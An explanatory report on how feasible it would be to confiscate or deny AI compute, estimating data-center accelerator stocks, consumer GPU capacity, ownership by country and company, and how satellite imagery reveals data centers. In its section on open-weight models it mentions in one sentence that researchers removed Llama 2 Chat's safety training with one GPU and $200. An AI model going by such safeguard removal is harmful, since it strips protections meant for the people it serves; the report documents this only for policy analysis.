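# Could AI Compute Be Confiscated? Large Data Centers and Dispersed Consumer Hardware

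## What does it mean to seize AI compute?

AI compute is the computing capacity used to train and run artificial intelligence models. It sits in physical chips, which a government can in principle confiscate, and the difficulty depends largely on where the chips are. A data center that draws 100 megawatts (MW) of electricity holds roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips. If a good gaming PC does a fifth of the work of an H100 (a round figure for illustration), the same nominal capacity takes 500,000 gaming PCs, most of them in private homes. A government could seize the data center at a single address, but to seize the PCs it would have to find out which homes have one and then go to half a million addresses.

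*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a study of how states could enforce AI treaties, estimates that 10,000 H100s draw about 10 MW, and the estimate for the data center scales up that figure. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) reports that a system of eight H100s consumes 10.2 kilowatts. At that rate, 100 MW would power about 78,000 chips, and fewer after accounting for networking, storage and cooling. The capacity is "nominal" because it only adds up the speeds of separate chips. For many AI tasks, the connection between chips matters as much as the chips themselves, and the home broadband that links gaming PCs is slower than the cables in a data center.

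### Units and machines

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as a multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of work, and FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measure speed. The H100 has a peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s at the 16-bit precision common in AI, so 100,000 of them have a combined peak of about 10^20 FLOP/s. Real programs reach only part of that speed, and Sastry and colleagues assume 30% in one calculation. At that rate, the 100 MW data center could repeat the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, in about eight days, if their figure of 2 × 10^25 FLOP for that training is right.

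Because chips differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of one H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two. The unit makes it easy to add up different kinds of chips, but it leaves out memory and the speed of communication between chips.

An AI accelerator is a chip for AI work in data centers, such as the H100 or Google's TPU. A consumer GPU is a graphics card sold to the public, mainly for games, that can also run AI models. Edge devices are phones, laptops and other machines that run AI where their user is. Brookings' *How AI's future will echo the rise of the PC* describes how such devices increasingly contain neural processing units, small circuits that let them run AI models without a data center. A cluster is a set of chips networked to work on one task. The chips can be far apart, but AI companies usually keep them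 in one building because communication is slower over longer distances.

Training creates or changes a model by adjusting its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a question. The difference matters for any seizure because training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, while running it can take far fewer. Sastry and colleagues estimated in 2024 that one copy can run on perhaps a few dozen chips. Smaller models can run on a single chip. Most AI compute still goes to inference, because companies run so many copies for so many users. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run.

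### Four steps

A seizure of compute consists of four tasks, and an actor can succeed at one and fail at the next.

The actor has to know that the chips exist. For accelerators, it can learn much of this from sales and production figures. Koopmanschap and Barten cite data from the research organization Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million accelerators to the companies that owned them.

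A government that knows who owns the chips still has to find them. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, accounted for just 15% of the same accelerators. A government with subpoena powers could presumably do much better by asking the owners. If an owner refused to answer, it would need satellite images, electricity records or informants.

Then the actor has to take the chips or disable them. Sastry and colleagues observe that whoever physically holds a chip can stop everyone else from using it by unplugging the network or the power. One switch does this for every chip in a data center, but if the chips are spread across half a million homes, somebody has to visit each one unless the owners hand over their machines voluntarily.

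Keeping control of seized chips is a permanent task. Guards and inspectors have to make sure that nobody uses the chips against the new holder's wishes, and newly made chips must not reach others. Koopmanschap and Barten consider both problems solvable for accelerators, at least technically, because inspectors can watch known chips in monitored facilities, and so few factories make advanced chips that a strong enough coalition could halt production. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail before control does, since smaller facilities are harder to find, while control over a chip whose location is known does not depend on the size of the building. However, their analysis leaves out consumer GPUs and sets aside legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles, which could easily be the greater difficulty in a real confiscation.

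### Capture and denial

Capture means taking compute in order to use it, while denial means only stopping others from using it. Denial is much easier, because an actor can achieve it by cutting the power, wrecking the cooling or smashing the chips. Capture requires that the chips, network, electricity supply and software all survive, and that people who know how to run them cooperate.

The distinction matters even more for dispersed machines. A government that collected 500,000 gaming PCs would still need to do a good deal of work to turn their graphics cards into a useful cluster. Seizing them makes more sense as denial, to keep other people from using the cards.

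### Who would do the seizing

A consolidator is a government, coalition or other actor that tries to bring all significant AI compute under its control. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) describes several futures for AI that serve as models for different consolidators. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to advanced AI development, and their ranking of these futures reflects that aim.

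A single state acting within its own borders has the most tools. It can order utilities to hand over electricity records, demand customer lists from sellers and send police to a site. Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate the cloud market outside China, so a government with authority over those three companies could reach a large amount of compute with a few orders. But a state acting alone has trouble finding small private holdings, and its orders do not bind foreign owners of chips abroad.

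For a coalition of major states, the nearest model is what Barnett and Scher call the "Off Switch and Halt", in which governments together build the means to monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and eventually use them. This mostly means denying access to compute. Members would declare their data centers when they join. Knowing what exists is the first task and the weak point, because each member has reason to suspect that the others declared less than they own. Koopmanschap and Barten think a determined state might hide a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They do not model how the United States and China would each check that the other enforces the rules at home, which may be the hardest part.

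A state can find the largest data centers in other countries because satellites can photograph them without anyone's permission, though aircraft need access to the airspace and electricity records need a cooperative utility. Seizing those data centers is harder, since the state must send troops or agents into another country and keep them there to hold the sites. Barnett and Scher describe two scenarios in which states act against AI projects abroad. In their "US National Project", the American government races ahead and tries to establish unilateral control over AI development worldwide. Under "Threat of Sabotage", countries slow each other down by damaging rival projects or threatening to. Sabotage only denies rivals the use of their compute, so it requires no occupation, but it works only while countries can see each other's projects. Barnett and Scher think they probably can as long as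 leading models need many thousands of advanced chips, but warn that this could change.

Some people want part of the world's compute to stay out of reach of anyone trying to consolidate power. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes the fear that advantages in AI compound, so that once a company or a state has power over AI infrastructure, that power becomes nearly impossible to reverse. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, has therefore argued for open models on consumer hardware, according to CryptoSlate's *Vitalik Buterin says Sam Altman should not get $7 trillion funding*. The hope in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) is that networks of small actors could also train capable models on such machines. But machines that a dictator can't reach are also out of reach of a legitimate government that wants to stop an attack, and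 Barnett and Scher rate the danger of misuse as high in a world where companies openly release very capable models. The industry is also moving away from small machines. Computers became smaller and spread to more people in the 1970s, whereas AI systems are growing and moving into ever larger data centers, as *All Watched Over* (2026) points out. Whether dispersed machines could restrain anyone depends on how much they can do without those data centers.

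### Why compute is a point of control

Sastry and colleagues, a group from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities, give the standard account of why governments can regulate AI through its hardware. They compare compute with the other main inputs to an AI model, chiefly data, algorithms and skilled people, and argue that compute has four properties that the others lack or have to a lesser degree.

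Large-scale AI compute is detectable because it needs tens of thousands of chips, housed in buildings the size of several football fields with large cooling and power supplies. But an owner could hide a data center underground or inside another industrial plant, and observers cannot tell from outside a building whether its computers run AI or something else.

Compute is excludable, since the holder of a chip can stop others from using it, and two people cannot use the same computing power at the same time. Algorithms are harder to restrict, because people can copy a published idea with almost no effort. The US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption method, in the 1970s and failed for this reason.

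AI compute is much easier to measure than a research team's talent, because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth.

AI compute comes from a concentrated supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. In 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten found the same bottlenecks, and also found that only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators need.

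Gaming PCs fit this description poorly. Anyone can look up a consumer GPU's speed, and its owner can keep other people from using it, but nothing about a house shows that it contains one. Excludability even works against the consolidator here, because half a million different people hold the chips, and each can refuse access.

Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments leave consumer-scale compute unregulated. Monitoring people's computers would expose much of their private lives. Controls on ordinary computing could also slow economic growth, and they would give the state a power that governments have often abused. Sastry and colleagues see little benefit in such controls, since hardly any individual could afford the compute for a leading model. By their estimate, data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of high-end chip production in 2022, so rules for those chips alone would leave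 almost everyone's machines untouched. American policy at the time was similar. An executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required owners to report clusters above 10^20 operations per second in a single data center, about the size of the 100 MW site described above. Other proposals set much lower thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten list a draft treaty that would monitor clusters of 16 or more H100s.

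Most of these reasons concern what a legitimate government ought to do, and a consolidator bent on total control might not care about them. Two of Sastry and colleagues' points are about feasibility. They did not expect phones and similar devices to be suitable for training the most powerful models or serving them to many users, and they did not expect any single actor to be able to control most of these devices. They were less confident about gaming cards. They wrote that no fundamental fact rules out training a model on many linked gaming GPUs, and that the loss of performance might not deter a motivated group. In 2024 they considered training across a massively scattered network technically infeasible. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes the progress since the start of 2025 as impressive but does not judge how far it will go.

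The rest of the argument assumes that copies of open-weight models would survive a seizure of chips. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them on an ordinary drive and share them, even if the original is removed from its website. Sastry and colleagues consider this one of the significant limits of the comparison between AI chips and enriched uranium. Blueprints alone have seldom enabled anyone to build a nuclear weapon, but a person with a model's weights and moderate skill can skip the expensive training. They can also alter the model cheaply. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200. The assumption does not extend to closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, often in the same data centers that a consolidator would want to seize.

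## How is AI compute divided between data centers and consumer machines?

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold AI accelerators equivalent to about 20 million H100s. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were already running, assuming chips take three months to go from sale to use in a data center. These totals exclude gaming cards, laptops and phones, for which no comparable count exists. The estimate below puts the theoretical capacity of the world's gaming cards at 3 to 23 million H100-equivalents. Their usable capacity is much lower because of small memories, machines that are switched off and slow home connections.

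### How Epoch AI counts accelerators

Most chip companies do not disclose how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates the number from revenue. For Nvidia, the largest seller, Epoch AI starts with the revenue from AI computing products that the company reports each quarter. It splits this revenue between chip models, mostly using what executives say on earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated price. For example, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, once gave figures of $100 billion in revenue from 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100), which is $25,000 per chip.

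Huang's figures can also be used to check Epoch AI's model. Up to October 2025, the model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, slightly more than he disclosed, and 2.54 million of the newer Blackwell chips, about 15% fewer than his 3 million. Epoch AI uses different methods for the other companies. Google buys its TPUs through the chip designer Broadcom, so Epoch AI estimates Google's spending from Broadcom's statements and the chips' price from production costs and profit margins. Amazon has disclosed volumes for one of its chips, Trainium2. For Huawei, Epoch AI relies on outside analysts.

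Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts chips into H100-equivalents by comparing their peak speeds in 8-bit operations, so Google's TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s. Nvidia's specifications list the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, twice its peak at 16 bits.

Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* counts roughly 20 million accelerators shipped by late 2025. That happens to be close to the number of H100-equivalents, because the newest chips, which are more than twice as fast as an H100, roughly offset the many that are weaker. Nvidia made about half of the chips and supplied over 66% of the capacity.

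Epoch AI's 90% confidence intervals mostly span a factor of two, and some revisions have been large. In January 2026, Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of Google's TPUs by 36%. In March, it cut its estimate of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million after taking Amazon's disclosures into account. The estimated total is steadier than its parts because the evidence is best for Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total. The count includes chips that have broken or gone out of use, but they make little difference while the stock is growing so fast that most chips are new.

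The stock of AI compute tripled during 2025. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, it grew 2.6 times, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Epoch AI estimates that about 12 million H100-equivalents had been sold by mid-2025, so the stock in mid-2026 should be about 31 million. Both inputs are rounded, so this total could easily be off by several million. Epoch AI also reports that the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times per year since 2024, compared with roughly sixfold in 2023, when Nvidia began selling the H100 in large numbers.

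Peak speed is a poor measure for some kinds of work. Epoch AI has therefore built a second index for agentic inference, in which a model works through a long task and has to keep a lot of text in memory. The index also accounts for memory size, memory speed and the links between chips. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the world's capacity by this measure grew 4.6 times in the year to mid-2026. One GB300, a recent Blackwell chip, counts for eight times as much as an H200 on the index, although the difference in peak speed is much smaller. The index is uncertain, because the GB300 reached only about half of the predicted output in a test with one large model. But gaming PCs are weak in memory and links, so a comparison by peak speed alone will make them look better at agentic inference than they are.

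### Owners

Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) held 71% of the world's AI accelerator capacity in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's capacity, or 5 million H100-equivalents, mostly because of its TPUs. Meta had about 2.3 million, which leaves around 7 million of the five companies' total for Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle.

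This share may have risen or fallen since then. Nvidia attributed slightly over half of its data center revenue in the quarter ending January 2026 to its five largest customers, which Epoch AI takes to be the same five companies, but other customers accounted for most of the growth. Broadcom also planned to start selling TPUs to outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic, so some of that capacity would no longer count as Google's. But the hyperscalers are still increasing their data center spending by about 70% a year.

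Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses "ownership" more loosely than legal title, assigning a rented chip to the cloud company that provides it, even if an AI developer uses it around the clock. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents and Anthropic probably had access to more than 1 million. Both companies rented nearly all of this capacity, so a government that took over the hyperscalers' data centers would also control much of the leading AI developers' computing capacity. xAI, now part of SpaceX, is an exception because it owns most of its chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably used 20% to 30% of the capacity in operation.

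The remaining 29% of the world's capacity, nearly 6 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, is outside the five hyperscalers. Chinese companies and smaller cloud companies such as CoreWeave own part of it. Epoch AI puts a significant minority of the world's capacity under "Other" and doesn't fully break down who owns it. The chips outside the hyperscalers are still data center chips, most of them in servers, but they belong to many more organizations than the hyperscalers' chips do.

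### Countries

Epoch AI estimates from customs records and production data that 72% of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States, about 10% in China (including chips China makes itself), and roughly 18% in the rest of the world. The American share appears to be rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch AI's numbers, puts it at 60% to 63% for each year from 2022 to 2024, 72% for 2025 and 78% for the first half of 2026.

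The 72% in the United States and the 71% owned by American hyperscalers overlap only partly, because the hyperscalers also build data centers abroad and other companies own chips on American soil. The US government could reach some chips by order through their location and others through their owner, so fewer chips are beyond its reach than either percentage alone suggests.

The Chinese total is the least certain of the national figures. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates it by counting the chips that China could have obtained and, separately, by working out how much compute its AI models would need. Both methods gave about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is only confident that this is right to within a factor of ten. The figure includes chips in other countries that Chinese companies use over the internet. The host countries, not Beijing, could seize those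 chips.

Smuggling accounts for much of the uncertainty about China's compute. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of the country's compute. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats the available data on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound for similar reasons. China received an estimated 18% of the world's AI chips, but its share of compute is smaller because these chips are weaker on average.

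### Large and small sites

The largest known AI data center is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It had 550,000 Nvidia chips in September 2026, according to a post by Elon Musk that State of AI Report's *Compute Index Sources* cites. Each of these Blackwell chips is roughly 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so the site has about 1.4 million H100-equivalents, or between 4% and 5% of the world's stock.

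Sites of this size are new. Epoch AI finds that the largest site in August 2024, a Google data center in Papillion, Nebraska, had 80,000 H100-equivalents, and that the record has doubled about every seven months since. China's sites seem to be much smaller. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has about 100,000 H100-equivalents, or 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2.

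A few sites hold most of the chips, and many small clusters hold the rest. The State of AI Report's list gives a rough idea of how uneven the split is. Its 25 entries for Hopper chips already in place total about 485,000 chips. (Meta's two clusters form a single entry, and Tesla's figure is in H100-equivalents.) The largest entry, Colossus 1, has 41% of the chips, and the top four together have 74%. The thirteen smallest, which include national supercomputers in Spain, Denmark and Singapore, have 6% between them.

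The list is not a random sample, because public research institutes usually announce the size of their machines, while cloud companies often don't. Hospitals, banks, universities and small companies with a few servers are mostly absent. Including them would make the typical entry far smaller, though the few largest entries would probably still make up most of the total.

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, is the most systematic study of cluster sizes. It covers 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025 and found that the performance of the leading systems doubled every nine months. The United States had about 75% of the performance in the dataset and China 15%. Companies had overtaken governments and universities as the main owners. However, the dataset covers only an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's capacity. Tech Jacks Solutions' *Epoch AI* gives the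 same figure for the updated version. Pilz and colleagues also excluded systems with less than 1% of the performance of the largest one at the time. The dataset is therefore useful for measuring the lead of the largest systems, but not for estimating how much compute is in server rooms with a few dozen chips.

Large sites are better documented. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers had grown to 86 sites by September 2026, with an estimated 44% of global AI compute. If the world total was about 31 million H100-equivalents, these sites held an average of nearly 160,000 each. The other 56% must include large sites missing from the catalog as well as all the small ones, and nobody has published a good estimate of the split between them.

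### Counting consumer hardware

*How much computing capacity exists in GPUs and TPUs in Q1 2023?* (2023), by the research group AI Impacts, is the only published attempt to add up the world's graphics chips, and it is now more than three years old. It estimates a total of 3.98 × 10^21 FLOP/s, with a range from 1.41 × 10^21 to 7.77 × 10^21. AI Impacts multiplied estimates of each year's worldwide spending on GPUs by the FLOP/s that a dollar bought that year, then subtracted the capacity of chips that had probably failed since. It assumed that chips last six years on average and called this part of the calculation highly speculative.

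This total is unsuitable as a figure for consumer hardware for three reasons. It includes data center chips, and probably also the basic graphics circuits built into ordinary laptops, which are of little use for AI. AI Impacts also measured speed at 32-bit precision, whereas Epoch AI's unit is based on 8-bit operations.

The difference in precision greatly affects the comparison. At 32 bits, an H100 does about 67 trillion operations per second. Dividing the AI Impacts total by that speed gives 59 million H100s, more than Epoch AI's count of all accelerators. But AI programs seldom need 32-bit numbers, and an H100 is about 30 times as fast at 8 bits because it has special circuits for multiplying large blocks of low-precision numbers. Recent gaming cards have fewer of these circuits and are only about eight times as fast at 8 bits as at 32. As a general rule, halving the precision doubles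 a chip's speed, so going from 32 to 8 bits makes it four times as fast. Applying that factor to the AI Impacts total gives about 8 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 3 to 16 million.

Another estimate starts from the number of graphics cards. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research counted about 35 million desktop cards shipped in 2024. If yearly shipments stayed roughly the same and cards last six years, about 200 million are in use. Gaming laptops add many more, but some of the desktop cards have broken or are no longer used. Valve, which runs the game store Steam, reported 132 million monthly users in 2021, which suggests a similar order of magnitude, though not every user has a separate graphics card. A range of 100 to 300 million cards seems reasonable.

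Steam also surveys its users' hardware every month. For years, mid-range cards such as Nvidia's RTX 3060 and RTX 4060 have been near the top of the list. The survey is voluntary, covers only Steam users and reports percentages without a total, so it is better for estimating the typical card than the number of cards. According to Nvidia's specifications, an RTX 4060 does about 120 trillion 8-bit operations per second, or 6% of an H100's rate. The much more expensive RTX 4090 reaches a third of the H100's rate. Many older cards lack the special circuits. The average card might do between 60 and 150 trillion operations per second.

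If each card has 6% of an H100's computing power, about 1.6 million gaming PCs would match a data center with 100,000 H100s. The estimate of 500,000 PCs used a round figure of a fifth of an H100 per PC, which fits only the better machines.

### From raw speed to useful compute

A simple formula turns the number of cards into useful H100-equivalents:

Useful compute = N × s × m × h × c ÷ 1,979 trillion

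N is the number of cards and s is their average speed in 8-bit operations per second. The other three factors are discounts. The factor m is the share of the cards' combined speed that comes from cards with enough memory, h is the fraction of time the machines are available, and c is the efficiency that remains when cards work together over the internet. The three discounts are assumptions, not measurements. The low and high cases use the following values.

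| Input | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Cards in use (N) | 100 million | 300 million |
| Average 8-bit speed (s) | 60 trillion | 150 trillion |
| Share with enough memory (m) | 25% | 60% |
| Time available (h) | 10% | 50% |
| Efficiency over the internet (c) | 5% | 50% |

The next table applies the factors cumulatively. The percentages are the consumer share of the combined stock of gaming cards and accelerators. The data center stock is 31 million H100-equivalents in the first three rows and 25 million from the fourth row on. The lower figure excludes the roughly one fifth of accelerators sold that are probably still waiting for installation, because it would be unfair to discount idle gaming PCs but not idle accelerators.

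| Step | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Both stocks at 32-bit speed | 26% | 73% |
| Both stocks at 8-bit speed | 3.0 million (9%) | 23 million (42%) |
| Only cards with enough memory | 0.76 million (2%) | 14 million (31%) |
| Only while available | 76,000 (0.3%) | 6.8 million (21%) |
| Working together over the internet | 4,000 (0.02%) | 3.4 million (12%) |

The first row applies the H100's ratio of 32-bit to 8-bit speed to every accelerator. Newer accelerators have a lower ratio, so the true consumer share in that row is probably even higher. The row mainly shows why it is misleading to compare hardware at a precision that AI programs rarely use.

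**Memory.** An H100 has 80 GB of memory, while an RTX 4060 has 8 GB. At 8-bit precision, each parameter takes up one byte, so a model with 8 billion parameters would fill the RTX 4060 and leave no room for the text it is working on. The low case counts only cards with at least 16 GB, and the high case those with at least 12 GB. These cards are also faster, so they make up a larger share of total speed than of the number of cards. Storing parameters at 4 bits makes models smaller, which would justify counting more cards. The largest models need hundreds of gigabytes and do not fit on any gaming card.

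**Hours.** A data center runs day and night, but most people turn off their PCs after using them. The low case assumes a machine is available for a little over two hours a day, and the high case assumes twelve. This discount depends on behavior, so it could change quickly. After a seizure of the large data centers, owners might leave their machines on all the time and rent them out at high prices, which would bring the consumer stock back up to the figure in the row above. They would have to pay for the electricity, and in many places it would be easy to notice millions of them doing this at once.

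**Connection speed.** An H100 can exchange up to 900 gigabytes per second with other GPUs in its server, which is 360,000 times faster than a home connection that uploads 20 megabits per second. This difference does not matter when each card runs its own copy of a small model and answers its own questions, because hardly any data has to travel. The fourth row applies to these jobs. The fifth row applies to jobs that cards have to share, such as training one model together. The efficiency lost on shared jobs depends on the method, and the range of 5% to 50% is only a placeholder.

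Multiplying all the low values together, and all the high values together, makes the range too wide, because the inputs are unlikely to be all low or all high at once. The geometric mean of the two cases gives a more plausible central estimate. For jobs that fit on one card, the world's gaming cards would provide about 700,000 H100-equivalents, which is 3% of total AI compute and about half of Colossus 2. For jobs that cards share over the internet, they would provide about 110,000, which is 0.5% of the total and about one-thirteenth of Colossus 2.

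### Macs, phones and other omissions

Apple's computers add little computing speed. Apple rates the AI circuit in its M4 chip at 38 trillion operations per second, about 2% of an H100, and earlier versions are slower. If there are 100 million Macs with Apple's own chips, averaging 20 trillion operations per second, their combined rated speed equals that of 1 million H100s. Macs matter more for running large models than for their speed, because their processor and graphics circuits share one pool of memory. Apple has sold a desktop Mac with 512 GB of it, more than six H100s have together. Few people bought one, but it can hold models that would otherwise need a server.

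The estimate above leaves out phones because they would add almost nothing to a shared pool of compute, despite their high combined speed on paper. The iPhone 16 has an AI circuit that Apple rates at 35 trillion operations per second, and there are billions of phones. If a billion of them averaged 10 trillion, they would have 5 million H100-equivalents, which is more than all gaming cards in the low case. But a phone runs on a battery, slows down when it gets hot, and typically has 8 GB of memory or less for everything it does. It can run a small model for its owner for a few minutes at a time.

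Epoch AI's count and surveys of gamers both miss the professional graphics cards that Nvidia sells for workstations and small servers. These cards often have several times the memory of a gaming card and would be more useful for assembling a hidden cluster, but their number is unknown. Epoch AI's count covers only flagship AI chips, and it rounds sales of the L40, a lower-grade data center card, down to zero, although an analyst had forecast $2 to $3 billion of L40 sales for 2023.

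### The weakest inputs

The estimate for data centers is much better than the one for consumer machines. Most of Epoch AI's figures for individual chips are uncertain by no more than a factor of 1.5 in either direction, and Epoch AI can check them against company disclosures. The gaming cards' capacity on paper is uncertain by a factor of seven or eight, before any downward adjustment. Better sales data could narrow that range considerably, since manufacturers know fairly well how many cards are in use and how fast they are on average.

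The discounts are harder to estimate. The range for internet efficiency spans a factor of ten, which makes it the least certain input for shared jobs. The hours, which span a factor of five, depend on how owners would behave in a situation that has never occurred. Memory is more certain because each card's memory is fixed, and the uncertainty is mainly about which models people would want to run.

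The consumer share is shrinking. If people buy 35 million new cards a year and each is a tenth as fast as an H100, the consumer stock gains a nominal 3.5 million H100-equivalents a year, minus the cards that fail. The data center stock gained about 19 million in the year to mid-2026. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, nearly three times the middle estimate of what all the world's gaming cards could contribute to jobs that fit on one card.

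For a consolidator, the accelerators outside the large companies may be a bigger problem than the gaming PCs. At the end of 2025, owners other than the five hyperscalers held nearly 6 million H100-equivalents, about eight times that same middle estimate. These chips have large memories and fast links, and most of them run all day. Some are in very large sites such as Colossus, but an unknown share is in small clusters whose owners do not appear in any public list.

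## How small must a facility be before it cannot be spotted from outside?

Satellite images will usually reveal an AI data center that draws more than about 10 MW, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, if nobody has tried to hide it. A 1 MW data center looks like a hotel or a supermarket from above, and a 100 kW one fits in a shipping container. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10 MW limit from a single test that included very few small sites, so the true limit could be lower. It could also be much higher for a site whose owner conceals it.

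### From a news story to a chip count

Epoch AI's catalog of data centers is the best public example of how much an outsider can find out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes a search that starts with news stories, company announcements, social media posts and other people's databases. These often name only a town or a county, so the analysts search the area in satellite images. For example, the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centers in Mississippi, some of them in Madison County. The analysts looked over the county, noticed a large stretch of freshly cleared land, and recognized the buildings there because they resembled an Amazon data center in Indiana. They also found Amazon and Microsoft sites by accident while looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in an Ohio business park.

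From above, a data center's main building looks much like a warehouse or a factory. Epoch AI distinguishes data centers by the equipment on and around the building. Cooling units, which are boxes with fans on top, sit on the roof or beside the walls. Backup generators, usually diesel, stand in rows along the building. A substation connects the site to the grid. In the United States, the substation is usually an open grey slab with boxes and cables, while in China it is often inside a building.

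Cooling equipment is also the best visible clue to a site's size. Almost all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling capacity has to roughly match the power draw. Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, says in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that his team often has little direct information about power and can estimate it from the cooling. The formulas are:

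IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

Total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

IT power is the electricity used by servers and networking. The cooling overhead accounts for heat from other sources, such as lighting and power supplies. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power. When it lacks better information, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else.

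Epoch AI estimates a cooling unit's capacity by counting and measuring its fans and comparing them with the specifications of hundreds of products. One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. This method gives 210.5 MW for the seven towers, or about 30 MW each. A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to about 212 MW.

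OpenAI's Stargate data center in Abilene, Texas, illustrates the whole process. Epoch AI already knew of the site from its earlier research. Free images from the European satellite Sentinel-2 are too coarse to show equipment but frequent enough to date the clearing of the land and the completion of the roofs. Sharper commercial images show substations, gas turbines, and rows of units with 24 fans each, which the analysts identified as air-cooled chillers. Crusoe, the developer, had published figures for the site's power capacity and number of GPUs. Epoch AI had six sources for the total power, which gave between 139 and 190 MW per building, and settled on 147 MW.

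The number of chips can be estimated from the power. With a PUE of 1.4, a building that draws 147 MW has 105 MW for IT. Nvidia's GB200 chips are rated at 1,200 watts each, and Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to include the rest of the server, the network and other IT equipment, which gives 2.1 kilowatts per chip. If the building holds GB200s, it would have about 50,000 of them, or 125,000 H100-equivalents. This calculation uses Epoch AI's default values, and Epoch AI's own figure for the site may differ.

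Product specifications suggest that the true cooling capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, though its estimates have been closer than that so far. In two cases Epoch AI learned the true capacity and found its estimates almost exactly right, and in others the model's estimates were 77% to 118% of a reference value. These checks somewhat overstate the model's accuracy because Epoch AI tuned it on the same reference data. Epoch AI expects 80% of its estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth.

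The errors are larger when analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated the power at 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious fans outside, though it can hold tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips and would then probably draw well over 10 megawatts. Even a large site can therefore lack visible fans, the most useful outward sign, without anyone trying to hide it.

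### Ajman and Memphis

Epoch AI relies partly on company statements, and companies sometimes exaggerate. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two sites with what their owners had announced or had permission to build.

The Emirati company Khazna is building a 100 MW data center in Ajman, with 20 halls of 5 MW each. In October 2024, it announced that work had begun, and a satellite image from the day before shows the site's outline and disturbed ground. In April 2025, it announced that the "steel structures" were complete, but images from late May and June still show foundation work, and the metal frame was only nearing completion in August. The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". But the company also pushed back its schedule, first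 promising to open the site by the third quarter of 2025 and later giving December 2026 for the initial phase.

In the spring of 2025, photographs from a chartered plane revealed a permit breach at xAI's Colossus 1 in Memphis. They showed 35 gas turbines, but xAI had been offered permits for only 15 temporary ones. xAI began removing the extra turbines after public complaints and later obtained approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October 2025 shows 12 turbines.

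Analysts can also estimate power from substations instead of counting fans, as they did in Memphis. The local utility had published a capacity of 150 MW for a planned substation. Images later showed another substation of about the same size, so the Federation of American Scientists inferred that it had a similar capacity, which the utility's announcements support. The estimates from cooling equipment were much less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 MW for a site with a published capacity of 300 MW.

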